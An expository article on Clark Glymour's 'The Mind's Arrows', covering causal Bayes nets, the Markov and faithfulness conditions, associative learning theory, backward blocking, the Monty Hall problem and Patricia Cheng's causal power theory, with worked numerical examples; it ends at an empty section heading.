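# Clark Glymour's "The Mind's Arrows" and Bayes nets in the psychology of causal learning

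## The book and the causal graphs it uses

*The Mind's Arrows* is a 2001 book by the American philosopher Clark Glymour about how people learn what causes what and how psychologists should draw causal conclusions from their own data. Glymour founded the philosophy department at Carnegie Mellon University. He, Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines wrote *Causation, Prediction, and Search* (1993), a treatise on using causal Bayes nets to infer causes from statistics. A causal Bayes net is a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects, paired with probabilities that fit the graph.

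The 14 chapters of *The Mind's Arrows* fall into four parts. The first chapter is an introduction. In the next two, on infants, Glymour asks how a baby could work out causes at all and how, having acted, it could tell which of its beliefs to revise. The following six cover adult judgement and include his case against associative learning theory and his extension of the psychologist Patricia Cheng's theory of causal strength. The last five are about researchers. Four of these discuss studies of brain damage, and the final one discusses *The Bell Curve*, the 1994 book on intelligence and social class by Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray.

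Glymour makes two claims about ordinary causal judgement, either of which could be true without the other. He holds that causal Bayes nets are the right standard for evaluating such judgements, and that they describe what people do when they learn causes. Towl, Halvorson and Craver, in *An elusive target*, a critical review of the book, likewise separate his descriptive model of human inference from his prescriptive advice, which they find in his treatment of neuropsychology and the social sciences.

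In *Learning Causes* (1998), a precursor to the book, Glymour warned against expecting people to follow the correct theory of causal inference outside simple problems. He pointed to logic, which hardly improved between Aristotle and the 19th century. He also cited an experiment that the psychologist Lance Rips had described in a lecture, in which students with no training in logic did worse on a second set of problems after trying a similar set and receiving the correct answers. In 1998 Glymour still treated it as an open question whether people can find causal structure the way the computer procedures do, but by 2001 he was proposing that they do something similar.

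### What psychologists were measuring

Most research on causal judgement at the time started from covariation, the difference that the presence of a candidate cause makes to the probability of an effect. Cheng and Novick (1992) noted that researchers generally regarded covariation as necessary, though not sufficient, for a sound causal conclusion. The usual measure was contingency, written ΔP:

ΔP = P(effect | cause present) − P(effect | cause absent)

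If 30 in 100 people who drink red wine get a headache, compared with 10 in 100 who do not, ΔP is 0.2. Several experimenters treated ΔP as the correct answer and any departure from it as a failure of reasoning.

Associative learning theory offered an account of how people learn the numbers. On this theory, a learner forms links between events that occur together, much as an animal does in conditioning. The leading version, the Rescorla–Wagner rule, adjusts each link according to the error in the learner's last prediction. David Shanks, a psychologist of this school, wrote in 1995 that such learning lets us predict and control events. Glymour agreed that people learn causes from associations, but he was puzzled by the claim about control, because knowing that two things occur together does not usually enable anyone to control either of them. Pavlov's dogs, for example, could not tell whether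 the bell caused dinner, dinner caused the bell, or something else caused both.

A rival camp, whose best-known members include Woo-kyoung Ahn, argued that people look for a mechanism, a process that leads from cause to effect, and don't rely much on associations.

### Unmarried people, cats and mice

An illustration from the mechanism camp serves well to introduce the graphs. In 1983 the psychologist Diana Baumrind described some British villages where the meadows held fewer field mice the more never-married people lived nearby. The village elders took marriage for an established cause of mice, until somebody realised that unmarried people bring cats. As a graph:

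unmarried people → cats → mice

Some invented figures illustrate what the arrows imply. Suppose half the villages have many unmarried people, and 80% of those villages have many cats, compared with 20% of the others. Mice are plentiful in 20% of the villages with many cats and in 70% of those with few. Following the chain from unmarried people to cats to mice, we find that mice are plentiful in 30% of the villages with many unmarried people and in 60% of the rest. ΔP is therefore −0.3 for unmarried people, while for cats it is −0.5. The more distant cause has the weaker association, as one would expect if its influence has to pass through the cats.

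Now compare only villages with many cats. Mice are plentiful in 20% of them, however many unmarried people live there. This is an instance of the Markov condition: given its direct causes, a variable is independent of every variable that is not one of its effects. With U for unmarried people, C for cats and M for mice, the condition lets the probability of any combination of values split into one factor per variable, each depending only on that variable's direct causes:

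P(U, C, M) = P(U) · P(C | U) · P(M | C)

The rules of probability alone would require P(M | C, U) as the last factor, but the Markov condition permits dropping U.

The condition applies to graphs that have no loops and that include every common cause of any two of their variables. Glymour points out that, within those limits, it must hold wherever each variable is a function of its causes and the outside influences on the system are independent of one another. He adds that almost every causal model he had seen in psychology or social science satisfies it.

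The graph can also be used to work out the effects of actions. An intervention sets a variable from outside, which removes the arrows into that variable and leaves the rest of the graph unchanged. In his review article *Learning, prediction and causal Bayes nets* (2003), Glymour draws the intervention as an extra variable with an arrow into the one it sets. The system keeps its original probabilities while the extra variable is off, and any other value removes the other arrows into the variable being set.

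Suppose a charity delivers cats to every village until all have many. Only 20% of villages then have many mice. The share with many unmarried people stays at one half, because the arrow from people to cats no longer operates. Before the charity came, 80% of the villages with many cats had many unmarried people. So the number of cats in a village is evidence about its people when someone observes it, but not when someone sets it by intervening.

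If this graph is right, the elders were not wrong, because marrying people off would reduce the number of cats and so increase the number of mice. Marriage would then be an indirect cause of mice.

### Common causes and colliders

For a plainer gap between observing and intervening, Glymour uses smokers. In the days of unfiltered cigarettes smoking stained people's fingers and also gave them lung cancer:

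yellow fingers ← smoking → lung cancer

People with yellow fingers get cancer more often than people without them, so ΔP, the difference between the two rates, is positive. Smoking causes both, and the Markov condition implies that yellow fingers and cancer are independent given smoking. If everyone had worn gloves all day, their fingers would have stayed clean, but the cancer rate would have been the same.

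Glymour and Cheng, in *Causal Mechanism and Probability* (1998), contrast two users of these data. ΔP gives useful information to an actuary who only wants to know who will die, but none to the Surgeon General, who wants to know what to change. The relevant quantity for the Surgeon General is a conditional contingency, which is ΔP calculated among smokers only or among non-smokers only, and it is zero in both groups.

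Their next case is graduate admission at the University of California, Berkeley, which rejected women at a much higher rate than men. Women had applied more often to programmes that rejected most applicants of either sex, and within programmes, sex and rejection were nearly independent. Here too the overall ΔP is the wrong measure of prejudice in the admission decisions, although the programme lies on a path between sex and rejection and is not a common cause of them.

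Holding other variables fixed can be a mistake when one of them is a collider, a variable with two arrows into it. A collider's causes can be independent and yet become dependent once its value is known. Suppose that parents' intelligence influences their child's intelligence, and that both influence how long the child stays at school, which makes schooling a collider. Among children who all stayed at school for many years, a less able child is more likely to have had able parents, since something must have kept the child there. Comparing children with equal schooling therefore distorts the association between parents' and children's intelligence, and gives a wrong estimate of how much the parents' intelligence matters.

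Whether to use plain ΔP, conditional ΔP or neither therefore depends on the causal graph, which the ΔP formula does not specify. This is Glymour's main reason for his claim about norms. An experimenter who scores people against ΔP has assumed a causal structure, perhaps without noticing, and participants may reasonably have assumed a different one.

### From associations back to arrows

So far the graph came first and the probabilities followed. A learner has to go the other way. Glymour imagines someone who knows nothing of cats or of English pet-keeping and has only the village statistics. All three pairs of variables are associated, and unmarried people and mice are independent given cats. Leaving aside faults of measurement, five simple explanations remain:

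- mice → cats → unmarried people
- mice ← something else → cats → unmarried people
- unmarried people → cats → mice
- unmarried people ← something else → cats → mice
- unmarried people ← cats → mice

The collider, unmarried people → cats ← mice, is not on the list because it would make unmarried people and mice independent overall and dependent given cats, the reverse of what the statistics show. If the learner knows that cats do not cause people to stay unmarried, only the third and fourth graphs remain, and in both of them cats influence mice. The learner still cannot tell whether the elders were right, because in the fourth graph something else influences the numbers of both cats and unmarried people, so weddings would not affect the mice.

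The list depends on a further assumption. Suppose that unmarried people reduce the number of mice directly, without involving cats, and that the number of cats depends on both, because unmarried people bring cats in and mice somehow keep them away. Every pair of variables in this graph is joined by an arrow, so the Markov condition implies no independence. Yet this graph could still produce the village statistics. The direct influence makes for fewer mice where there are more unmarried people. Comparing only villages with the same number of cats adds an association in the opposite direction, because cats are a collider. Where many unmarried people raise the number of cats, there must tend to be many mice to offset the increase. If the two associations balance exactly, unmarried people and mice are independent given cats, as they are in the simple chain.

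Faithfulness, the assumption that the only independencies in the data are those the Markov condition implies for the graph, rules out such coincidences. Glymour defends it partly on mathematical grounds. For linear systems, and for variables with finitely many values, almost all the probability distributions that satisfy the Markov condition for a graph are also faithful to it. In the example of unmarried people and mice, the slightest change in the strength of one influence would upset the balance.

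That defence concerns the range of possible strengths and does not show how strengths arise in practice, where a regulated system may well offset one influence with another. Faithfulness can also fail when some variables completely determine others, and Glymour allows that many everyday causal relations may be close to deterministic. He suggests that knowing the order of events may make up for this, because a learner who knows the order needs only the weaker assumption that separate mechanisms do not cancel perfectly. Scientists have disagreed sharply about explanations that rely on such cancellation. The sociologist Hans Zeisel resigned from the supervisory board of an experiment for the US Department of Labor after the experiment's leaders used one to rescue their favourite hypothesis.

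### The dispute over mechanisms

Ahn and colleagues (1995), in *The Role of Covariation Versus Mechanism Information in Causal Attribution*, presented good evidence from a series of studies that people seek out information about causal mechanisms and prefer it to information about covariation. Someone who wants to know why a particular driver crashed yesterday tends to ask what might have happened on that drive, not how often this driver and others crash. This preference is sensible, because many things covary without either causing the other, and a known process between two events is a reason to think their association is not a coincidence. Ahn and the other mechanism theorists also drew a stronger conclusion, that people rarely learn causal relations from covariation and instead apply mechanisms they already know.

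Glymour and Cheng accept that people prefer mechanisms but reject the opposition between mechanisms and probabilities. In the examples that mechanism theorists give, a mechanism is either a chain of causes between the candidate and the effect or a common cause of both. The cats that link unmarried people to mice form such a chain, which a causal graph represents with two arrows. This graph predicts that mice and unmarried people should be independent given cats, and that the association between them should vanish if someone holds the number of cats constant. Frequencies that contradict these predictions are evidence against the proposed mechanism.

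Glymour and Cheng then ask where knowledge of the links comes from. That cats reduce mice is a piece of causal knowledge. A villager may know a mechanism behind it, and perhaps another behind that, but the series has to end in links for which the villager knows no mechanism. If people learn any of these basic links, they do so without knowing a mechanism, and the mechanism view does not explain how. If the basic links are all innate, people only ever discover the consequences of what they already know and where it applies. Glymour and Cheng liken this to Plato's *Meno*, the dialogue in which Socrates treats learning as recollection.

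Glymour answers the point about rare exceptions by arguing that the moments when a person learns grammar are also rare in a lifetime of talking, yet nobody thinks first-language learning is unimportant for that reason.

Glymour's argument from basic links seems right, but it doesn't fully support his descriptive claim. Some causal knowledge must come from a source other than known mechanisms, but that source need not be a pattern of conditional independencies. A child might learn the basic links by pushing things or by watching one object strike another. Later evidence also raises doubts about the descriptive claim. *Causal Mechanisms*, a review chapter, reports that beliefs about mechanisms can override evidence of covariation, and even the Markov condition. People who reason this way are not following Glymour's norm, though it may still be the right standard for judging their reasoning.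 By 2003 Glymour suspected a more complicated process, in which people generalise the causal relations they have learned and then use them as mechanisms in narrower cases.

### Psychologists' own inferences

In the second half of the book, Glymour uses the graphs to examine how researchers draw conclusions about the mind. Neuropsychologists diagram the mind as boxes and arrows and test the diagrams on patients whose brain lesions have destroyed some of the components. Suppose that ten of twenty patients cannot read a word aloud and ten cannot repeat one they hear. The same ten may fail both tasks, which suggests damage to a shared component, or a different ten may fail each. The totals for each task are the same in both cases, so researchers need to know how each patient did on both tasks to distinguish them. Glymour (1994), in *On the Methods of Cognitive Neuropsychology*, showed that even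 with this information, very different architectures allow the same patterns of loss if partial damage to a component can remove only the more demanding of the capacities that use it.

Herrnstein and Murray used regression to estimate how IQ affects outcomes such as unemployment, holding parents' social and economic status fixed. Glymour (1998), in *What Went Wrong?*, objected that something they had not measured, such as parents' attitude to learning, might influence both IQ and the outcome. Regression would then show an effect of IQ even if there were none. He also argued that even if their causal diagram were correct, a graph with no arrow from IQ to the outcome would fit the independencies it implies equally well, so no analysis of those independencies could have shown that IQ was a cause.

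## The case against associative learning theory

Glymour's claim about how ordinary people learn causes had a well-established competitor in associative learning theory, which accounted for many of the same judgements without a causal graph. His advice to researchers could be sound even if the associative theory was right about ordinary people. Shanks and Anthony Dickinson wrote in 1987 that causal judgements reflect "no more than the strength of the relevant association" (quoted in Buehner et al., 2003). Shanks and Dickinson relied on a rule that Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972 to describe Pavlovian conditioning in animals, and that psychologists later applied to people.

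### The Rescorla–Wagner rule

After each trial the rule changes the associative strength, V, of every cue that was present:

ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV)

ΣV is the combined strength of all the cues present, which serves as the learner's prediction. λ is 1 if the outcome occurs and 0 if it does not, so the term in brackets is the prediction error. The learning rates α and β depend on how noticeable the cue and the outcome are. ΔV is zero for an absent cue.

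Suppose that αβ is 0.5 and that food follows a light three times, then follows the light and a tone together:

| Trial | Cues | Error | Light afterwards | Tone afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | light | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | light | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 3 | light | 0.25 | 0.875 | 0 |
| 4 | light and tone | 0.125 | 0.9375 | 0.0625 |

The two strengths now add up to 1. The learner predicts the food perfectly, so the tone stays at 0.0625 however often the pair appears. Without the first three trials, one trial with both cues would have given each of them 0.5. Psychologists call this effect blocking. Leon Kamin made it famous with experiments on animals in the 1960s, and a theory based only on how often two things occur together would not predict it.

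The rule also treats the surroundings as a cue that is present on every trial. In the earlier example of red wine, 10% of people get a headache without wine and 30% with it. The surroundings settle at a strength of 0.1 and the wine at 0.2, which equals ΔP. These are equilibrium values, at which the average change over further trials is zero. David Danks, a philosopher and psychologist who worked with Glymour, analysed such equilibria in *Equilibria of the Rescorla-Wagner model* (2003). When there are two possible causes, the equilibrium strength of one can equal its conditional contingency in the absence of the other. On many problems, a learner who only corrects errors can therefore reach the same number that a statistician would calculate.

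### The tank and the plane

In *Selective Associations and Causality Judgments*, Baker, Mercier and colleagues (1993) had people play a video game in which a tank crossed a minefield. The player could camouflage the tank. Each game lasted 40 trials. In the game that Glymour discusses, 75% of camouflaged tanks got through safely, compared with 25% of the others. A plane appeared whenever the tank got through safely and never otherwise. Players rated the effectiveness of the camouflage on a scale from −100 to 100, and their mean rating was 6.

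Glymour's 2003 review gives the success rate with camouflage as about 65%. This seems to be a slip, since his 1998 paper gives 75%, as does *Asymptotic judgment of cause in a relative validity paradigm* (Baker, Vallee-Tourangeau and Murphy, 2000), which describes the original design.

If ΔP is the correct measure, the players should have answered 50. In *Selective Associations in Causality Judgements II*, Baker and Mazmanian (1989) had already described a similar result as an "error" that was interesting because the Rescorla–Wagner rule predicts it.

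Players decided for themselves when to use the camouflage, so the number of trials of each kind varied. For someone who camouflaged half of the 40 tanks, the expected cases are:

| | Plane appeared | No plane |
|---|---|---|
| Camouflaged | 15 trials, all safe | 5 trials, none safe |
| Not camouflaged | 5 trials, all safe | 15 trials, none safe |

When the plane appeared, every tank was safe, camouflaged or not, so the conditional contingency is 1 − 1 = 0. When the plane did not appear, no tank was safe, so the conditional contingency is 0 − 0 = 0. Camouflage and safety are associated overall only because the plane appeared more often with camouflaged tanks.

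The psychologist Barbara Spellman had pointed this out in 1996, and Glymour restated her point with graphs. The plane did not actually affect the tank's safety. The program used the player's choice and a random number to determine the tank's fate, then showed or withheld the plane to match. The players could not have known this, and the story they read suggested that the plane might protect the tank. Glymour argues that the story and the frequencies left them with two possible explanations. The first is that camouflage brought the plane, which made the tank safe. The second is that camouflage had no influence on safety, and something else, such as moving the joystick, both camouflaged the tank and brought the plane. The right rating for camouflage is zero on the second explanation, and also on the first if "effectiveness" means the effect of camouflage with other causes held fixed. In those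 cases, a mean rating of 6 was nearly optimal.

The weakness of this defence is that the players chose when to camouflage, so they were intervening and not just observing. Camouflaging a tank raised its chance of survival from 25% to 75%, so anyone who wanted tanks to survive should have camouflaged all of them. A player could call the camouflage useless only by crediting the movement of the joystick instead of the paint, or by taking the question to be about the direct effect alone. But the question was ambiguous and 50 was not the only reasonable answer, so the charge of irrationality still fails.

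However, the experiment does nothing to refute the associative model. If the plane has a strength of 1 and the camouflage and surroundings have strengths of 0, the model predicts 1 on every trial with the plane and 0 on every trial without it. These predictions are always right, so the strengths stop changing, and the camouflage stays at 0. Baker and colleagues said in 1993 that the model could account for their results. Vallee-Tourangeau, Murphy and Baker (1996) observe in *Judging the Contingency of a Constant Cue* that it makes the same prediction here as a theory in which people calculate conditional contingencies.

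The results of longer games were somewhat difficult to explain with either theory. In 2000 Baker and colleagues extended the games to 120 trials and had 22 students rate the camouflage after 20, 40 and 120 trials. When the plane was a perfect sign of safety, the mean ratings were 8.4, −12.5 and −18.2. In a game where the plane appeared at random, the mean stayed close to 49. The final rating of −18.2 is below the predicted zero, but the standard error was about 10, so the difference may be due to chance.

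A second experiment, with 18 students, gave stronger evidence against the Rescorla–Wagner rule. Half of the camouflaged tanks survived and all of the others were destroyed, and this time the plane appeared exactly when a tank was destroyed. The rule predicts that ratings of the camouflage will rise briefly above those in a control game and then sink as the surroundings take over its associative strength. After 120 trials the mean rating was still 65, compared with 30 in the control game. The conditional contingency in the absence of the plane could not explain the ratings either, because it can't be calculated when every tank without camouflage comes with a plane. Baker and colleagues concluded that a different associative model, John Pearce's theory of how learning generalises between similar situations, fitted more of their data.

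### Backward blocking

To show that people do something other than associative learning, Glymour needed judgements that the associative learning rule could not produce. One of his examples in the book is backward blocking. People first see two cues together, followed by an effect. When they later learn that one of the cues produces the effect alone, they lower their estimate of how strongly the other cue causes it.

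A machine lights up when certain blocks are on it. Blocks A and B light it together, and then A lights it alone. Many people then think B is less likely to be able to light the machine. With αβ at 0.5, the Rescorla–Wagner rule gives each block a strength of 0.5 after the first trial. The second trial raises A to 0.75, but B stays at 0.5 because it was absent, and more trials with A alone would not change it.

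A Bayesian learner starts with probabilities over the possible causal graphs and revises them as data come in. Suppose the learner thinks that each block has a 1/3 chance of being a cause, independently of the other, and that the machine lights up whenever at least one cause is on it and at no other time. Every trial then eliminates the graphs that contradict it, and the remaining probabilities are scaled up to add to 1:

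| Causes of the light | At the start | After A and B light it | After A lights it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 4/9 | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 2/9 | 0.4 | 2/3 |
| B only | 2/9 | 0.4 | 0 |
| both | 1/9 | 0.2 | 1/3 |
| *Total for B* | 1/3 | 0.6 | 1/3 |

The probability that B is a cause rises to 0.6 after A and B together produce the effect, then falls back to 1/3 when A produces it alone. B has not failed to produce the effect, but the learner no longer needs it to explain the first trial.

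Causal graphs alone would not give this answer. The graph with an arrow from A only and the graph with arrows from both blocks fit the two trials equally well. B never appeared without A, so no test of independence can distinguish the graphs, and a learner with no prior probabilities has no reason to think B an unlikely cause. The size of the drop also depends on the prior. If each block's prior probability of being a cause had been 5/6, B's probability would have risen to 6/7 and then returned to 5/6, a fall of about 0.02 instead of 0.27. Backward blocking therefore supports a causal learner who has some idea in advance of how common causes are.

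*Bayes and blickets* reports five studies that directly tested whether adults' and 4-year-olds' causal judgements depend on the prior probability that an object is a cause. The experimenters varied this probability and whether causes worked every time or only sometimes. The adults' judgements were numerically close to the Bayesian predictions, while the children's agreed with them in direction. These results are more informative than backward blocking alone because they show that judgements change with the prior as Bayesian calculation predicts.

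### Danks and Mackenzie's hidden cause

Danks and a colleague, Mackenzie, looked for causal structures on which the two theories would give opposite answers. Glymour reports their work in his 2003 review. Participants saw case after case showing whether two possible causes, C1 and C2, and an effect, E, were present. They then said whether each candidate caused E. Each of the two experiments used data from two structures, and one structure, which appeared in both, contained a cause U that the participants never saw or heard of. The predicted answers for C1 and C2 were:

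| Structure | Causal Bayes net | Rescorla–Wagner |
|---|---|---|
| C2 ← C1 → E (first experiment) | yes, no | yes, no |
| C1 → E ← C2 (second experiment) | yes, yes | yes, yes |
| C1 → C2 ← U → E (both) | no, no | yes, yes |

The theories make different predictions only for the last structure. In that structure, C2 and E are associated because U influences both. C1 and E are independent, but they can become dependent when C2 is held fixed, because C2 is a collider. With the probabilities that Danks and Mackenzie used, both conditional contingencies differ from zero, and so do the equilibrium strengths under the Rescorla–Wagner rule.

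A learner who uses the graphs can avoid this mistake. C1 clearly influences C2, so if C2 influenced E, C1 should be associated with E, unless some other influence exactly cancelled the association. C1 and E are not associated, so C2 probably does not cause E, and a hidden common cause would explain why C2 and E are associated. This is fairly sophisticated reasoning to expect from people watching a series of cases.

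In the first experiment, 33% of the participants Glymour counts gave the Bayes net answers for both structures, and in the second, 20% did. Guessing yes or no at random would get all four answers right about 6% of the time, so some people apparently reached the right answers without guessing. Only 2 of the 114 people gave the answers the Rescorla–Wagner rule predicts.

Those percentages exclude many participants. The most common response in the whole sample was that nothing caused anything, and Glymour leaves out the people who gave it because a preliminary test should arguably have excluded them. Including them would lower both success rates. They also happened to be right about the structure with the hidden cause, where the correct answer is "no" twice, so it is hard to tell a sound inference there from a failure to notice anything. Even among the 114, most people's answers matched neither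 theory. The experiment is evidence against the Rescorla–Wagner rule as a general account of causal judgement, but it supports Glymour's own account only modestly, since it shows at best that a minority reason in the way he describes.

### Monty Hall

The book also discusses the Monty Hall problem. A prize is behind one of three doors, and you choose door A. The host knows where the prize is and must open a losing door that you did not choose. He opens door C. Should you switch to B?

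You should switch. If the prize is behind B, the host had to open C. If it is behind A, he could have opened B or C and would have picked C half the time. All three doors were equally likely at the start, so B is now twice as likely as A, and switching wins with probability 2/3.

Glymour represents the problem as a collider:

your choice → door opened ← location of the prize

In the Monty Hall problem, the contestant's choice of door and the location of the prize are independent. Both restrict which door the host can open, so they become dependent once the contestant sees which door he opened. Glymour proposed an experiment based on this structure to test causal Bayes nets against the Rescorla–Wagner rule.

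In 2004 the psychologists Bruce Burns and Marieke Wieth published four experiments testing the idea that people find the Monty Hall problem hard because they do not understand colliders. In 13 earlier studies with standard versions, an average of 85.5% of participants had stayed with their first door. Burns and Wieth rewrote the problem as a competition, which makes the causes of the outcome easier to see. Marginal Revolution's *The Intuitive Monty Hall Problem* (2019) presents a similar version by the economist Joshua Miller. One of three boxers always beats the other two, who are evenly matched. You guess which one he is, and the remaining two fight. The winner is now a better bet than your boxer, since he has beaten someone and yours has not.

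People did better with the competitive versions and were also better at answering questions about how the outcome came about, including one about what would have happened under a different causal structure. Those who answered these questions correctly were more likely to solve the problem whichever version they had. Training in the collider principle also helped people solve the standard version.

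These findings suggest that understanding the causal structure helps, but they also show that this understanding is usually limited. *Equiprobability principle or "no change" principle* (Burns, 2017) reports that 51% of participants switched in one of the 2004 versions, yet most still put the chance of winning at 50%. In the standard version, only 2% gave the right percentage.

In a 2017 experiment, Burns told people that the prize was behind door A 30% of the time, behind B 60% and behind C 10%. He asked them to imagine picking A and seeing the host open one of the other doors. If the host opened C, switching to B would win 80% of the time. If the host opened B, switching to C would win 40% of the time. Of 266 participants, four gave the correct figure. About half gave answers consistent with assuming that the host's action had changed nothing, such as the remaining door's original probability.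 This is the mistake one would expect from people who do not treat the opened door as evidence.

*Likelihood neglect bias and the mental simulations approach* offers a rival explanation that does not mention causal structure. It attributes the errors to people's neglect of likelihoods, in this case how probable it was that the host would open C given each location of the prize. The two explanations are compatible, because someone who misses the arrow from the prize to the opened door has no reason to consider those likelihoods. Under either explanation, though, most people fail at the inference that a causal Bayes net makes automatically. A defender of Glymour's descriptive claim has to say that people use the graphs only on some problems, and explain which ones.

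### The associationists' replies

Backward blocking refutes only the version of the rule in which the strength of an absent cue does not change. In 1994 Linda Van Hamme and Edward Wasserman proposed a revision that gives a cue a negative learning rate when the learner expects it but it does not appear. Suppose this rate is −0.2 in the example with the blocks. When A alone lights the machine, the error is 0.5, so B's strength falls from 0.5 to 0.4, and more trials with A lower it further.

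Dickinson and Burke offered a related account in 1996, in which seeing cue A brings cue B to mind because the two appeared together earlier. Learning about B then goes in the opposite direction from learning about A. On this account, backward blocking should depend on whether people remember which cues were paired, a condition that the simple Bayesian calculation does not include.

With revisions like these, the drop in B no longer distinguishes the theories, but the effect of the prior may. Neither the learning rates nor the memory of pairs depends on how common causes are, so to explain the findings of *Bayes and blickets*, an associationist would have to add that information, perhaps through the cues' starting strengths. This could be done, but the adjustment would need its own justification, whereas in the Bayesian account the effect follows from the calculation.

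Some experiments also favoured the associationists. Vallee-Tourangeau and colleagues asked students to judge whether two viruses caused a disease, on the evidence of 40 fictitious patients at a time. One virus was present in every patient, so its contingency was undefined because patients with it could not be compared with patients without it. The students still gave it higher ratings when the disease was more common, lower ones when the other virus was positively related to the disease, and higher ones when that relation was negative. The Rescorla–Wagner rule predicts all of these effects. The result counts against the theory that people calculate conditional contingencies, but not against Bayesian theories in general, because a Bayesian learner could also rate a constantly present virus lower when another virus explains the illness.

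Another line of research concerned the direction of causation. Two causes of one effect are rival explanations of it, but two effects of one cause are not rivals, so a learner who thinks in causal terms should show blocking only in the first case. The Rescorla–Wagner rule ignores causal direction and treats whichever events are presented first as cues.

Baker and Mazmanian found no competition between effects when pressing a space bar could have two effects on the screen. A strong connection with one effect raised people's estimates of the connection with the other, once the researchers had excluded three of the 18 participants because they were insensitive to the strong connection. The rule explains the lack of competition but does not easily explain the increase.

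*Contrasting Associative and Statistical Theories of Contingency Judgments* (Mehta, 2000), a doctoral thesis supervised by Baker, examined the question in seven experiments. The first five favoured the associative rule. Blocking occurred when two events preceded one, whether the two were causes or effects, but not when one event preceded two. In three of those experiments, however, participants had to make predictions after seeing the first event but before seeing the two that followed. When Mehta removed this prediction task, blocking appeared in every arrangement, which neither theory had predicted.

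Even ordinary blocking may be less automatic than the Rescorla–Wagner rule implies. Competition between cues follows from the rule's arithmetic, so it should happen whenever people learn. But Schmidt and De Houwer (2019), in *Cue Competition and Incidental Learning*, found no blocking in a task that paired colours with words when people had no instructions to learn the relations. This result fits poorly with the rule and makes it more plausible that blocking in people depends partly on deliberate reasoning about what explains what.

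In *Explaining Four Psychological Asymmetries in Causal Reasoning*, Cheng, Novick and colleagues (2007) argue that associationist models, among which they count Van Hamme and Wasserman's revision, cannot explain four asymmetries in the way untrained people infer causes. They propose instead that people go beyond the associations they observe and estimate the unobservable power of a cause to produce its effect.

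## Cheng's causal power as a Bayes net

Cheng defines the power of a cause as the probability that it produces its effect when it is present and no other cause is acting. In *From Covariation to Causation*, Cheng (1997) proposed that people estimate this probability from the frequencies they observe. She called this the power PC theory, short for the causal power theory of the probabilistic contrast model.

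In Cheng and Novick's earlier probabilistic contrast model, people compute ΔP over a focal set, the cases they consider relevant. For example, someone asking what started a forest fire thinks only of forests. Oxygen is present in all forests, so it makes no difference within the focal set, but a dropped cigarette does. The model accounted for many judgements but did not explain why people sometimes refuse to conclude anything from a ΔP of zero.

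Cheng gives an example from her own life. She suspected that certain foods gave her hives, so a doctor scratched a grid on her back and put a different food on each scratch. Hives came up at every spot, including a scratch with no food on it. Cheng turned out to be allergic to scratches. ΔP was therefore zero for every food, but the doctor did not conclude that the foods were harmless.

### From frequencies to power

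Cheng considers a candidate cause C of an effect E and groups all the other causes of E, known or unknown, as A. She assumes that C and A each produce E with a certain probability when present, that they do so independently of each other, that these probabilities do not depend on how often C and A occur, and that nothing else influences E. To estimate C's causal power from frequencies, the learner must also believe that A is as common with C as without it. This condition fails for yellow fingers and lung cancer, since smoking is more common among people with yellow fingers.

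Let q be the power of C, and b the probability of E when C is absent. Only A can produce E in those cases, so b reflects both how common A is and how strong it is. When C is present, E occurs if C produces it, if A produces it, or if both do:

P(E | C present) = q + b − qb

Subtracting b gives ΔP:

ΔP = q − qb = q(1 − b)

and therefore:

q = ΔP / (1 − b)

The learner does not need to know what the other causes are or how strong each of them is.

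Cheng illustrates the formula with a population in which 95% of smokers and 90% of non-smokers get lung cancer. ΔP is only 0.05, but 90 in every 100 smokers would have got cancer anyway, so smoking could make a difference only to the other ten. Five of those ten get it, so the power of smoking is 0.05 / 0.10 = 0.5.

Glymour and Cheng add that everyone in this population has had heavy exposure to asbestos, and ask what smoking would do elsewhere:

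| Cancer rate without smoking | Cancer rate with smoking | ΔP | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.5 |

Someone who used the ΔP of 0.05 to predict the danger of smoking in a place without asbestos would underestimate it tenfold. Causal power still applies there because it does not depend on how common the other causes are. A prediction based on power would fail if asbestos changed the strength of smoking, since the two would no longer act independently. Novick and Cheng (2004) extended the theory to pairs of causes that work jointly, such as a flu virus and a weakened immune system.

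A preventive cause can act only where the effect would otherwise have occurred. If it has power p to stop E, then P(E | cause present) = b(1 − p), which gives:

p = −ΔP / b

*From Covariation to Causation* (Buehner, Cheng and Clifford, 2003), which shares its main title with an earlier paper by Cheng, describes two imaginary trials of headache drugs, each with eight treated and eight untreated patients. In the first trial, all eight untreated patients and six of the treated ones have headaches. In the second, four untreated patients and two treated ones do. ΔP is −0.25 in both trials. But the first drug helped two of the eight people it could have helped, a power of 0.25, while the second helped two of four, a power of 0.5.

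When the effect always occurs anyway, b is 1, and the formula for a generative cause divides zero by zero. This happened in Cheng's allergy test, where the hives would have been the same whatever the food's power. The formula for a preventive cause also divides zero by zero when b is 0, for example when researchers test a headache drug on people who have no headaches. Cheng reports that participants who could express uncertainty did so when the effect always occurred. Without that option, participants gave ratings about midway between "cause" and "not a cause", whereas a learner using plain ΔP would have answered zero.

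Cheng claims only that people follow a qualitative version of this algebra, so her theory predicts the order of their ratings but not the exact numbers.

### The noisy-OR gate

Cheng's papers contained no causal graphs. Glymour (2013), in *Psychological and Normative Theories of Causal Power and the Probabilities of Causes*, a 1998 conference paper put online in 2013, credits Peter Spirtes with noticing that Cheng's theory of generative causes was a noisy-OR gate. In this model, each cause that is present has an independent chance of producing the effect, and the effect occurs if at least one of them succeeds.

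The graph is C → E ← A. Imagine a switch on each arrow that is on with a probability equal to the power of that cause. In any single case:

E occurs = (C is present and its switch is on) OR (A is present and its switch is on)

The first bracket is true with probability q when C is present, and the second is true with probability b. The brackets are independent, so the probability that at least one is true is the sum of the two probabilities minus their product, q + b − qb. This is Cheng's equation, and her formula for power follows from it. Her assumption that C and A occur independently is represented in the graph by having no arrow between them and no common cause. For a preventive cause, AND NOT replaces OR, because E occurs only if A produces it and the preventer does not stop it.

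Glymour wanted to extend Cheng's theory, not refute it. He called it the best supported psychological theory of how people judge causal power from covariation. In *Learning Causes* he praised it for attributing a sensible aim to people without requiring extraordinary powers of calculation. Cheng had already thanked him in 1997 for clarifying it. He criticized her for leaving the graph implicit and covering too few cases, but he thought that once the graph was drawn, a little mathematics would extend the theory to much more complicated systems.

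The graph does not specify a learning process. In his 2003 review, Glymour reports that Danks had found a trial-by-trial rule, similar to Rescorla and Wagner's, whose equilibria for a single cue are Cheng's powers. So a learner could in principle estimate causal power by correcting errors, without remembering any frequencies.

### What the graph adds

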